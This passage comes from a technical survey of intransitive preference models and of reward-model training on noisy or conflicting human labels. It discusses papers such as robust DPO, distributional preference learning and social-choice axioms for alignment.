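where s(i) is the weighted sum of item i's features and each a(k, l) is an unknown number. The log-odds are bilinear, which means that they are linear in either item's features when the other item stays fixed. If a(k, l) is positive, the term favours the item with more of feature k relative to feature l. The bracket is the same determinant as in a rank-two model, except that the points in the plane are known measurements. With d features there are d weights and d(d − 1)/2 products, so ten features give 55 unknowns however many items there are.

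This model fits the three shoes in the running example exactly, even with every s(i) set to zero. The required values are 7/9 for comfort and durability, −8/9 for comfort and style, and 5/3 for durability and style. For A against B, the bracketed terms are 4, 2 and 1, so the sum is 28/9 − 16/9 + 15/9 = 3.

The same values predict that D, the new shoe in the earlier example, loses to A 75% of the time, almost always loses to B, and beats C 99.8% of the time. The salient feature model, fitted to the same three probabilities, predicted that D beats all three. This disagreement shows how much a prediction about a new item depends on the assumed form of the model, and three comparisons are not enough to tell which prediction is better.

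Niranjan and Rajkumar estimate the ranking in five steps.

1. For each compared pair, convert the fraction of wins into log-odds.
2. Rotate the feature vectors into a convenient set of axes, which loses no information.
3. Find the d × d table of products that best fits the observed log-odds by least squares, subject to a limit on its nuclear norm. If some weighted sum of the features is the same for every item, this table can also absorb the score differences.
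4. Use the table to fill in the log-odds of every pair, reduce the resulting matrix to the chosen rank, and convert it into probabilities.
5. Rank the items by Copeland counting, using these probabilities.

### Why features reduce the number of comparisons

Without features, nothing is known about an item until it appears in a comparison. If pairs are drawn at random, just covering all n items takes on the order of n log n pairs. Features allow comparisons of some items to provide information about others.

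Niranjan and Rajkumar prove that, for a fixed accuracy, on the order of d² log n pairs are enough. Ignoring constants, 500 items with five features would need about 155 pairs instead of 3,100. With 20 features, as in most of their simulations, they would need about 2,500, so the reduction is large only when d² is much smaller than n. The bound also grows as one over the fourth power of the smallest log-odds between any two items, so halving that log-odds multiplies the bound by 16.

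The model can represent cycles, but the theorem assumes that the true preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which rules them out. The guarantee is limited in this way because its measure of error is the share of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order, and that share cannot reach zero when preferences are cyclic.

In simulations with 500 items, the method produced better rankings than a low-rank method that ignores features. Niranjan and Rajkumar also tested it on ten kinds of sushi with six features, ranked by 5,000 customers, and on ten cars with four features, compared by 60 people. It usually found two of the four most popular kinds of sushi, which the method without features did not always do. But ten items form only 45 pairs, while d² log n is 83 for the sushi, so these data cannot test the predicted saving. Each customer ranked the sushi, so any cycles would come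 from pooling the customers' rankings.

Saha and Rajkumar (2018), in *Ranking with Features*, count the required pairs more precisely for a Bradley–Terry model with features, which allows no cycles. They draw a graph that links related items. If the feature vectors of α unlinked items can be combined to give every other item's, only those α scores are unknown. Each compared pair gives an equation in some of these scores, so they work out how many random pairs are needed before each of the α items can be assigned its own equation. This is a matching problem, which they solve with a classical theorem about graphs.

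The number of pairs needed depends on how the items are related as well as on how many features they have. If the items fall into r separate groups, with each item linked to every other item in its group, then on the order of r log r pairs are enough. For 1,000 items in 20 groups, that is about 60 pairs, ignoring constants. If the links form a ring or a star, the bound returns to n log n.

### Drawing the deciding feature at random

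In the salient feature model, a fixed rule picks the features for each pair. In *Distinguishing Feature Model for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons*, Parhi and Rajkumar (2023) make the outcome depend on chance and on the feature that best separates the two items. Their model includes Bradley–Terry as a special case. With only three features per item, it can produce cycles of any length, but not every pattern of preference.

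Suppose that a single feature decides each choice between two of the shoes, and the shoe ahead on that feature always wins. The feature with the largest difference decides with probability q, and one of the other two decides the rest of the time. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability q. If q is above one half, these choices form the usual cycle. If people pick one of the three features at random without regard to the pair, q is one third and the cycle runs the other way. People who care about the same features can therefore have opposite cycles, depending on how strongly large differences attract their attention.

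The triangle inequalities do not limit q, which can be as high as 1, because the choice of feature depends on the pair. Under the top-1 rule, the same feature always decides a given pair, and all the randomness comes from the logistic function.

Parhi and Rajkumar also treat the features as unknown. They learn the features from the comparisons with a Siamese network, which processes both items with the same weights, and the features can be read directly from the trained network. The network predicted at least as well as standard methods on both artificial and real data. But a learned feature has no name like "durability", so it is hard to decide whether people would want it to count in a full ranking.

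### Gaussian processes

The bilinear model assumes a particular formula for the log-odds. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) lets the log-odds be almost any smooth function of the two feature vectors. It models this function with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The kernel of the process, k(u, v), sets how closely the function's values at points u and v should agree, and is usually large when the points are similar.

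An older method, from 2005, puts a Gaussian process on the items' scores. The covariance between the log-odds of u against u′ and those of v against v′ is then

k(u, v) + k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(u′, v).

Chau and colleagues replace this with

k(u, v) k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′) k(u′, v).

Both formulas change sign when the two items are swapped. But if u beats u′, the older method raises the predicted chances of every item similar to u against all opponents. The new method raises them only against opponents similar to u′, so an item can be strong against one kind of opponent and weak against another. If k(u, v) is the dot product of the two items' features, the new method reduces to the bilinear model without its score difference.

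Chau and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough kernel, the method can approximate any bounded, continuous log-odds function that changes sign when the two items are swapped and approaches zero at extreme feature values. They credit earlier researchers with the kernel and a weaker version of the theorem.

The method also finds groups of items that can be ranked within a group but not across groups, as when an online shop infers preferences from searches that cover several kinds of product. If there are m such groups and the log-odds between groups are zero, the matrix has rank at most 2m. Applying an ordinary clustering algorithm to its 2m leading singular vectors recovers the groups.

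Chau and colleagues' method outperformed the older one on all their real datasets, and they take this as support for their view that preferences without a consistent ranking are very common. The results are good evidence against models based on score differences but weaker evidence of cycles, because a more flexible model would also do better on the four cars described earlier, which have an obvious order.

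The same idea works with neural networks. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) describes a network f that takes both items as input. The prediction is f(x, x′) − f(x′, x). On artificial data where the outcome depended strongly on the particular pairing, this network greatly outperformed RankNet, which gives each item one score. The gap narrowed as that dependence weakened.

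### Covariates of items and covariates of pairs

These models predict cycles but do not show how much of the cyclic part the features explain. Okahara and colleagues set out to measure this. They write the log-odds as the sum of three terms:

L(i, j) = β·x(i, j) + [s(i) − s(j)] + c(i, j).

Here x(i, j) lists the covariates, or measured properties, of the pair, and β lists their weights. The score differences are the transitive part of what the covariates leave unexplained, and c(i, j) is the cyclic part.

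A covariate of a single item, such as its price, enters as the difference x(i) − x(j). These differences sum to zero around any triangle, as score differences do, so such covariates can only change the scores. A covariate of a pair of items must change sign when i and j are swapped, but it need not sum to zero around a triangle, so it can produce a cycle.

The models described above fit this pattern, although they start from features of single items. The products in the bilinear model and the masked differences in the salient feature model are properties of a pair. An item's feature can therefore help explain a cycle if its effect depends on the opponent.

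Many combinations of the three terms give the same log-odds, so the data alone cannot determine the terms. Okahara and colleagues therefore add three constraints.

- The scores add up to zero.
- The unexplained cyclic part is a sum of flows round triangles, and of all the sums that give the same result, the model uses the one with the smallest squares. Ten items form 120 triangles, but their cyclic part contains only 36 independent numbers.
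- The unexplained transitive and cyclic parts are both orthogonal to every covariate.

The last constraint attributes everything the covariates can explain to them. This makes the split unique but not causal. If an unmeasured property varies with a covariate, the effect attributed to the covariate includes the effect of that property.

### Shrinking the cyclic part

Okahara and colleagues give the coefficients of the cyclic part a horseshoe prior, a distribution with a high peak at zero and very heavy tails, to avoid fitting noise. One shared scale pulls all the coefficients towards zero, and a separate scale for each lets a few stay large when the data strongly support them. The researcher does not have to decide in advance whether the data contain cycles.

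The fitting procedure draws thousands of log-odds matrices from the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data. For each draw, one can check which form of stochastic transitivity holds. Suppose i usually beats j, j usually beats k, and the triangle sum is t. Then

L(i, k) = L(i, j) + L(j, k) − t.

The strong form requires t to be at most the smaller of L(i, j) and L(j, k), the moderate form at most the larger, and the weak form at most their sum. In the running example these two log-odds are 3 and 6, and t is 10, so even the weak form fails. The posterior probability of a condition is the share of draws in which it holds for every triple.

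This directly tests whether a consistent order exists, but the result must be interpreted carefully when many pairs are close. A single triple can violate the condition, and random error can easily change which item appears to be preferred in a near-tie. A high probability of intransitivity may therefore come from many uncertain triples rather than a clear cycle.

Okahara and colleagues also propose two ways to report the results. A blockwise ranking sorts items into ordered groups and separates two groups only if every item in the higher one probably beats every item in the lower one. A dominance graph shows each pair whose direction is sufficiently certain, including pairs that form a cycle. In both cases, the researcher sets the expected share of wrong claims.

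### Simulations

Okahara and colleagues simulated ten items with three covariates and 20 comparisons of each pair. They varied the share of the log-odds explained by the covariates from 10% to 90% and repeated each setting 100 times. A good method's 95% intervals should contain the true log-odds about 95% of the time.

| Model | Intervals containing the true log-odds | Average width | Seconds per fit |
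|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 36% | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| Bradley–Terry with item covariates | 36% | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| Clustered model of Spearing and colleagues | 67% | 1.01 | 639 |
| Okahara and colleagues' model without covariates | 93% | 1.74 | 1.3 |
| Okahara and colleagues' model with covariates | 92% | 1.45 | 1.3 |

The two models that allow no cycles gave narrow intervals that missed the true values. Adding covariates had little effect on how often the intervals contained the true values but narrowed them, mainly by reducing the uncertainty about the cyclic part. However, the comparison favours the new model because Okahara and colleagues generated the data from it. They also gave the unexplained cyclic part as much weight as the unexplained transitive part, which guaranteed that the models without cycles would do badly.

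### Canaries and guanacos

The first real dataset records 10,693 fights with a clear winner among ten domestic canaries between June 1936 and March 1937. The five males and five females formed five mated pairs. H. H. Shoemaker, who published the data in 1939, noted that males usually dominated females but that a female tended to dominate her own mate in the breeding season.

Okahara and colleagues used sex as a covariate for each bird and whether the two birds in a fight were mates as a covariate for each pair. The estimated effect of being male was 1.77 in log-odds, which would give a male an 85% chance of beating a female who was not his mate. Between mates, an effect of −1.94 slightly more than cancelled this advantage and lowered his chance to about 46%. The posterior probability that mating reversed the male advantage was 0.98.

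The cyclic part made up 43% of the sum of squares of the log-odds. The covariates explained 82% of the transitive part and 34% of the cyclic part. Sex alone cannot produce a cycle, so all of that 34% came from the mate covariate. For example, a female, a15, usually beat her mate, a55, who usually beat another male, a39, but a39 usually beat a15.

Every posterior draw was intransitive. With the expected share of wrong claims held to 0.1%, the blockwise ranking put all ten birds in one group and so gave no order. Relaxing the limit to 1.3% separated one female from the rest, and relaxing it further changed nothing. The dominance graph was more informative, showing that every male dominated more birds than any female did.

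Each pair fought an average of 238 times, so these cycles are unlikely to be noise, and the mate effect is a real feature of the birds' behavior. But two thirds of the cyclic part remains unexplained, and some of it may come from pooling nine months of fights. If a pair's relationship changed with the season, combining the months could create a cycle that never existed at any one time, as with the adviser who preferred a different meeting place each day. Okahara and colleagues' model cannot test this explanation because its covariates stay fixed for each pair.

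The second dataset has only 503 interactions among nine adult guanacos, relatives of the llama, and the analysis used no covariates. The posterior probability of weak stochastic transitivity was 0.63, so it remains unclear whether the condition holds. The group's only male ranked last in every blockwise ranking. The order among the eight females was much less certain, and the finer distinctions depended on the choice of prior.

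Both groups were small, and the method would be hard to use on much larger ones. With 100 items, the cyclic part has 4,851 independent numbers, and each fitting step uses a matrix of about that size. Estimates for pairs that never met are extrapolations. Covariates reduce the error for these pairs, but a cyclic effect specific to them would not show up in the data.

### Asking people which features they use

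The salient feature estimator requires data on which features people use for each pair, which can be collected by asking them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two items they prefer, which one they prefer on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The method treats any feature that a person does not mention as irrelevant to that pair, then creates extra comparisons by swapping the two items' values on those features and keeping the same winner. For example, if someone picks shoe A over B because of comfort and doesn't mention durability or style, the method adds three comparisons, with durability swapped, style swapped, or both.

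Peng and colleagues fit a single score that is linear in the features, so their model cannot produce cycles. A masked comparison provides no information about the weights of the ignored features, but the swapped comparisons pull those weights towards zero, because a large weight on durability, for example, would mispredict some of them. This suits people who do not care about durability at all, but not people who overlook it only when comfort stands out. The same answers could instead serve as the selection function, with one list of features for each pair.

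In simulations with six-feature mushrooms, the method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate score than learning from ordinary pairwise choices did. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The method also did better in a flight-booking task with eight features, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant ones from people's written descriptions.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and split them into three groups of 12, which answered different sets of questions. The people who answered all three kinds of question supplied the most useful data, and did not take significantly longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. Those who answered the feature questions without describing what mattered took longer. Adding a question is unlikely to reduce the work, so differences between the people in such small groups may explain part of this result.

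The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is identifying the features that affect people's choices. Peng and colleagues gave participants a formula for how tasty each mushroom was and trained them to apply it, so everyone knew which features counted. People who choose by their own taste may not know which features influenced their choices.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates what a person values from how much each feature matters in a given situation. Someone may always want a kitchen robot to be careful, but its distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The method shows the person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature, with "equally" as a possible answer. A network trained on these answers adjusts the feature's raw measurement to the situation, which gives a calibrated feature.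 Ordinary comparisons then determine the weights of the calibrated features.

The researchers simulated three tasks for a robot arm and compared their method with others that learn from several tasks at once. It reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the comparisons, and was up to 15% more accurate with only five to ten comparisons. Its advantage was smaller when all three features in a task depended on the situation. The simulated users followed the structure that the method assumes, which probably helped it.

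Twelve people then taught the system their own preferences about how a robot should carry a sharp or blunt utensil. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the raw measurements, even after 25 answers. The ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. For distance from a person, six of the 12 described similar preferences and the other six described five variations, so a single selection function for everyone would have misrepresented many of them.

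A calibrated feature depends on the situation in which an option appears, but not on the other option, so each option has one score in a given situation. The method can explain why someone's choices change between situations, but not why their choices within one situation form a cycle.

### Fitting heuristics to choices

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) infer people's shortcuts from their choices instead of asking about them. In their model, a person first edits each feature, for example by replacing the number of dependants with a yes or no, and then adds up the edited values and compares the totals. How the person edits one feature can depend on the value of another.

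Cousins and colleagues derive this model from axioms about choice. One axiom, which they call weak transitivity, requires that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C. Despite its name, this axiom is much stricter than weak stochastic transitivity. Together with some technical conditions, it forces the probabilities to depend on a difference between scores, which rules out cycles.

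The axiom also rules out some shortcuts that psychologists have found. For example, Tversky's employer ignores small differences in IQ, which editing can only imitate by rounding each IQ to a band. If X and Y fall in the same band, and so do Y and Z, then X and Z do too, so the employer would ignore IQ in all three comparisons and the cycle would disappear.

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study and 40 in another, then tested it on the 30% of choices left out of training.

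| Model | Study 1 | Study 2 | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited features | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

Editing was barely more accurate than logistic regression on the real choices, so its accuracy is almost no evidence that people edit features in this way. It improved more clearly on logistic regression for simulated people whose rules the researchers had written. The fitted model recovered one of these rules, which gave a point for having any dependants and another for waiting more than six years.

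The advantage for data from real people is that the fitted rules are easy to read. In the rules fitted to one participant, whether a patient had any dependants mattered much more than how many. The years of life that a transplant would add counted only for patients with no dependants, and past crimes mattered little. Cousins and colleagues say studies with users are needed to determine whether these rules match the participant's reasoning.

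They also suggest that people could inspect the fitted rules and replace any that reflect fatigue or bias. This could help with cycles too if a model let the rules depend on the pair being compared. A person who saw that a feature had been left out of one comparison could say whether it should have counted, which the choices and features alone don't show.

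## Training reward models on noisy and conflicting human labels

Most reward models are Bradley–Terry models in which a neural network computes the scores, so contradictory labels affect them as they affect any Bradley–Terry fit. Labels contradict one another when raters make random mistakes, when raters disagree, or when something consistently distorts particular comparisons in one direction. A modified training loss can correct for random mistakes if their rate is known, but it does not help with disagreement or systematic distortion. Methods that treat both as mistakes can discard evidence of what some people prefer.

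### What random label flips do

Suppose that each label has the same probability e, below one half, of recording the wrong response as the winner. If i truly beats j with probability p, the recorded probability is

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

Flips therefore multiply every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, which is 0.8 when e is 0.1. No probability crosses one half and the larger of two probabilities stays larger, so the majority choices don't change, and any of the three forms of stochastic transitivity that held before the flips still holds. Borda scores shrink in the same way, so with equal counts and enough data the Bradley–Terry fit returns the same order.

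Random label flips shrink large log-odds by a greater proportion than small ones. With a flip rate e of 0.1, log-odds of 3 fall to 1.83 and log-odds of 6 fall to 2.18, and no pair can exceed 2.20. If the true log-odds are 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 6 for A over C, the triangle sum (A over B, plus B over C, plus C over A) rises from 0 to about 1.5, and scores can no longer fit the recorded probabilities exactly.

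Flipped labels can change the order when people compare only some pairs. Suppose W, X, Y and Z have true scores of 6, 5, 2.5 and 0, and people compare only W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. After 10% of the labels flip, the fit puts W 2.18 above Z, X 1.65 above Y, and Y 1.65 above Z. X is then 3.31 above Z, so it ranks above W.

Flips cannot create or remove a cycle. In the running example, flipping 10% of the labels lowers the three probabilities to 0.862, 0.898 and 0.685, and the triangle sum from 10 to 4.8. But heavier noise can hide where the cycle came from. At a flip rate of 29%, the three probabilities add up to just under 2, so a mixture of people with consistent orders could also have produced them.

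### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects for flipped labels in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is β log(π/π₀), where π is the response's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The training loss is still the Bradley–Terry loss, ℓ(h) = −log σ(h), where h is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

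The corrected method has four steps.

1. Compute h for the recorded label.
2. Compute the loss for that label, ℓ(h), and for the opposite label, ℓ(−h).
3. Combine them into [(1 − e)ℓ(h) − eℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2e).
4. Average the result over all comparisons and minimise it.

To see why this works, let h be the score difference under the true label, and suppose the recorded label is wrong with probability e. On average, the two terms with ℓ(−h) cancel, and the terms with ℓ(h) add up to [(1 − e)² − e²]ℓ(h) / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, this equals ℓ(h), the loss on clean labels.

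Because ℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + h, the corrected loss equals ℓ(h) − eh/(1 − 2e). The second term adds a constant force that widens the score difference in the direction of the label, whether the label is right or wrong. Right labels outnumber wrong ones, so this force points the right way on average. But unlike the force from the ordinary loss, it doesn't fade as the difference grows. If each pair has only one label and the network is flexible enough to fit every pair separately, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the differences without limit.

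Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds the two losses as (1 − e)ℓ(h) + eℓ(−h). This discourages extreme scores, but it pulls probabilities toward 0.5 after label noise has already done so. With e at 0.1, label noise lowers a true probability of 0.953 to 0.862, and smoothing lowers it further to 0.790. The corrected loss restores it to 0.953.

Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that training with the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as training on clean labels, where e is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

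The researchers tested the loss by training GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and they flipped 40% of the labels on the 10,000 training pairs. They also applied the correction to the ordinary method of training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

| Labels and loss | Average reward, direct optimisation | Average reward, with a reward model |
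|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

This test favours the method, because the noise had exactly the form that the correction assumes. The differences were smaller on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, with e set to 0.1. Training with the corrected loss improved Llama 2 7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for the ordinary loss and 39% for label smoothing. Real raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones, so no single value of e is right for every pair.

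### Treating bad labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop the assumption of a constant flip rate. They assume instead that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and a few are arbitrarily wrong. Each label gets its own adjustment δ, which they add to the score difference h, and the loss includes a penalty of λ|δ|, with λ between 0 and 1. For given scores, the best adjustment is

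δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − h).

The adjustment is positive only if the model gives the recorded winner less than a 1 − λ chance of winning. With λ at 0.8, it affects only labels whose recorded winner had less than a 20% chance under the model. In the ordinary fit, a label's influence on the scores is one minus its predicted probability, so the least likely labels have the most influence. The adjustment caps each label's influence at λ.

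Bukharin and colleagues prove that if there are no more corrupted labels than unknown scores, the learned scores are as accurate as they would be with clean labels, up to a constant factor. But the theorem uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1, which makes every adjustment zero. The guarantee therefore also holds for the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and does not show that the adjustments help.

In experiments on three simulated robots, with three kinds of label noise at three levels each, the method beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings. In one setting, a hopping robot earned 65% of the return it could earn with the true reward, up from 41%. The researchers then applied the method to Llama 2 7B without adding noise, using Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The win rate against the starting model rose from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts per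 task, chance could explain part of these gains.

The method gave positive adjustments to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, which suggests that many were mistakes. But a label from someone with unusual tastes would also differ from the fitted model's prediction and an AI judge's choice.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, discard the pairs and put all chosen behaviours in one set and all rejected ones in another. They then train a network to tell random subsets of the two apart. The reward for a new behaviour is its similarity to the chosen set, so a single wrong label has little effect. On simulated control tasks, the method's performance stayed stable as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 20%, while rival methods' performance fell by up to 73% on some datasets.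 At 40%, every method performed worse. The researchers did not test the method on language models, and it still gives each behaviour one reward regardless of what it is compared with.

### Why these corrections cannot repair a cycle

If labels are flipped at random with probability e, the correction replaces each recorded probability p′ with (p′ − e)/(1 − 2e). This moves every probability away from one half and never across it, so the correction strengthens a cycle. For example, if each item in a cycle beats the next 60% of the time, correcting for a 10% flip rate raises that to 62.5%.

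Breaking the cycle would require a flip rate above one half on at least one pair, and the comparisons do not show which pair. No flip rate can explain some distortions. In the salient feature model of the three shoes, people would choose A over B 38% of the time if they considered every feature, but they choose A 95% of the time because only its comfort stands out. Flipping labels on this pair could only produce a figure from 38% to 62%.

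The outlier method can be worse than leaving the cycle in place, because it can treat the majority of the labels on a pair as outliers. In the running example with equal counts, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives C a 34% chance of beating A. With λ at 0.6, the method would start by treating every label for C over A as an outlier, although these are 73% of the labels on that pair.

### Hidden differences between raters

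*Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was or what instructions they followed. When labels from different contexts are pooled and each pair is compared equally often, the learned rewards rank the options by their Borda scores.

The Borda order does not reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another. The paper describes a chatbot that advises students applying to college, most of them from well-off families. Suppose that information about grants for low-income students is worth 10 points to one student in five and −1 point to each of the other four. Including it adds 1.2 points on average, but a response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with one that leaves it out, so the reward model gives it a lower score. The paper proves that no method can always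 recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Borda voting also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, since they can help their favourite response by marking down its closest rival.

The proposed remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and sets the probability that a beats b to

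Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The other version predicts the probability of each of several fixed score levels. The first cannot produce a cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins at least half the time. The second can, but since it treats the scores as independent, it is subject to the same limit as dice and could not reproduce the running example.

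The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's dataset, in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They left the criterion used for each pair out of the model's input, then measured how often it ranked a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
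|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed score levels, all labels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score levels, all labels, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores penalises those that some raters would score very low. This more than halved the rate for the version with fixed score levels. The predicted distributions also revealed the hidden context. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

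Using a low percentile is a choice about whose judgment should prevail. A low percentile works here because the researchers wanted harmlessness to override helpfulness when they conflicted. In the college example, it would count against the grant information, because students disagree about its value.

### Reward learning can overrule a unanimous preference

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, offers another way to judge reward learning. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of its basic requirements, or axioms, to reward models that are weighted sums of features. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one response above another if every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to agree with the majority on every pair if some weighting of the features would do so.

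Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss violates both axioms, as does a broad class of other convex losses. In an example adapted from their proof, six raters in ten give two features weights of 1 and 2, and the other four give them −1 and 0. The responses P, Q and R have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near copy: P′ is (1.95, 1), Q′ is (0.95, 1) and R′ is (−0.05, 0.05). Every rater values R′ 0.05 more than R and so prefers it. But if every rater compares every pair without error, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the features weights of about 0.23 and 0.07, which put R′ below R. The weights depend mostly on the larger differences among P, Q and R, which the raters disagree about.

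If each response had its own free score and comparison counts were equal, the fitted scores would match the unanimous preference, because R′ would have a higher Borda score than R. The problem arises because the model must score every response with the same few weights. Ge and colleagues argue that the result is relevant to real reward models, since the last layer of the network is a weighted sum of features. But training also changes those features, so a large network is more flexible than the theorem assumes.

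Fitting the majority choices instead of the individual labels satisfies the majority axiom, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on majorities can always respect unanimous preferences, as the Pareto axiom requires. Their rule, "Leximax Copeland subject to PO", builds on Copeland counting and satisfies both axioms. However, the axioms provide little guidance on cycles, because the majority axiom does not apply when majority choices form a cycle and the Pareto axiom constrains only unanimous pairs. The running example has no unanimous pairs.

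### Cleaning the data before training

Developers can also keep the ordinary loss and remove or correct suspect labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 million public comparisons in two stages. In the first, people checked labels with search engines and other tools, and language models labelled similar pairs using the human-checked ones as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, looked for pairs like those it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times, which produced about a million comparisons. In the second, reward models and language models checked the remaining data without human help. The researchers kept 26 million pairs in all and trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on them.

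The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. Cleaning the data mattered more than its quantity, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier experiment brought no improvement over the small starting dataset.

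Human checking contributed most. In one round of the first stage, it raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. The instructions and tools given to annotators also made a large difference. Annotators with guidelines, search engines and other tools improved the score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two responses.

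None of these steps checks for cycles, but a filter in the second stage removes them. It keeps a pair only if the pair's label agrees with a reward model trained on human-checked data. Because that model gives each response a single score, the labels that pass cannot form a cycle. If a filter applied the order A, B, C to the running example, it would delete the 73% of A–C labels that favour C. The remaining labels would suggest that everyone prefers A to C, and reversing the deleted labels would add more apparent support for A.

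This kind of filter mostly removes errors when a question has a correct answer, such as whether code runs, but on questions of taste it may remove the preferences of a minority, or even of a majority. The benchmarks would not necessarily reveal this, because they score a model on whether it picks the one response marked as better. On PPE Preference, a benchmark of real people's choices, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, against 64.2 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model, trained on the cleaned data, therefore predicts typical choices better, but its score does not show whose preferences the filter removed.

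### Telling disagreement from noise

Anonymous forced choices, the usual data, cannot show how much of the disagreement between raters is noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that such data reveal only the overall share of raters who choose each response. A 50–50 split may mean that everyone is guessing, that half the raters firmly prefer each response, or that nobody has a preference but the form required an answer. A developer might average out the guesses in the first case, personalise the model for the two groups in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

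Two changes to data collection distinguish raters who are guessing from raters who firmly disagree. Letting raters answer "no preference" shows how many were forced to choose, and asking the same rater twice shows how stable the answers are. Two raters differ half the time whether they are all guessing or are evenly and firmly split, but a rater who is asked twice gives different answers half the time when guessing and never when firm. In general, the rate at which different raters disagree minus the rate at which a rater's own two answers differ measures lasting disagreement, provided that each rater's two answers are independent apart from that rater's stable tendencies.

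In the experiment on legislative districts described earlier, the rates were 46% between people and 35% within one person, so lasting differences between people account for only 11 of the 46 percentage points.

Repeating a few questions across a large dataset would give a similar estimate for chatbot responses, but estimating the split for every pair would take far more labels. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, each pair had 512 anonymous labels, up to 64 repeats, and 64 answers that allowed "no preference". A rater may also give stable answers without careful thought, for example by always choosing the longer response. We can tell whether a cycle belongs to one person only if the same rater judges all three pairs.

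### Asking people to choose among three

Another option is to show raters three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each person's scores for all the items come from one joint normal distribution. For example, if people who like one detailed answer usually like another, the scores of those two answers are positively correlated.

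Pairwise choices cannot identify the correlations between people's scores for different responses, however many choices are collected. If three responses have the same average score, each wins half its comparisons, whatever the correlations. When the scores are independent and vary equally, each response is the favourite of a third of the people. But when the first two responses are so alike that everyone scores them almost equally, the third can be the favourite of half the people, and the other two of a quarter each. Asking people to pick the best of the three distinguishes these cases.

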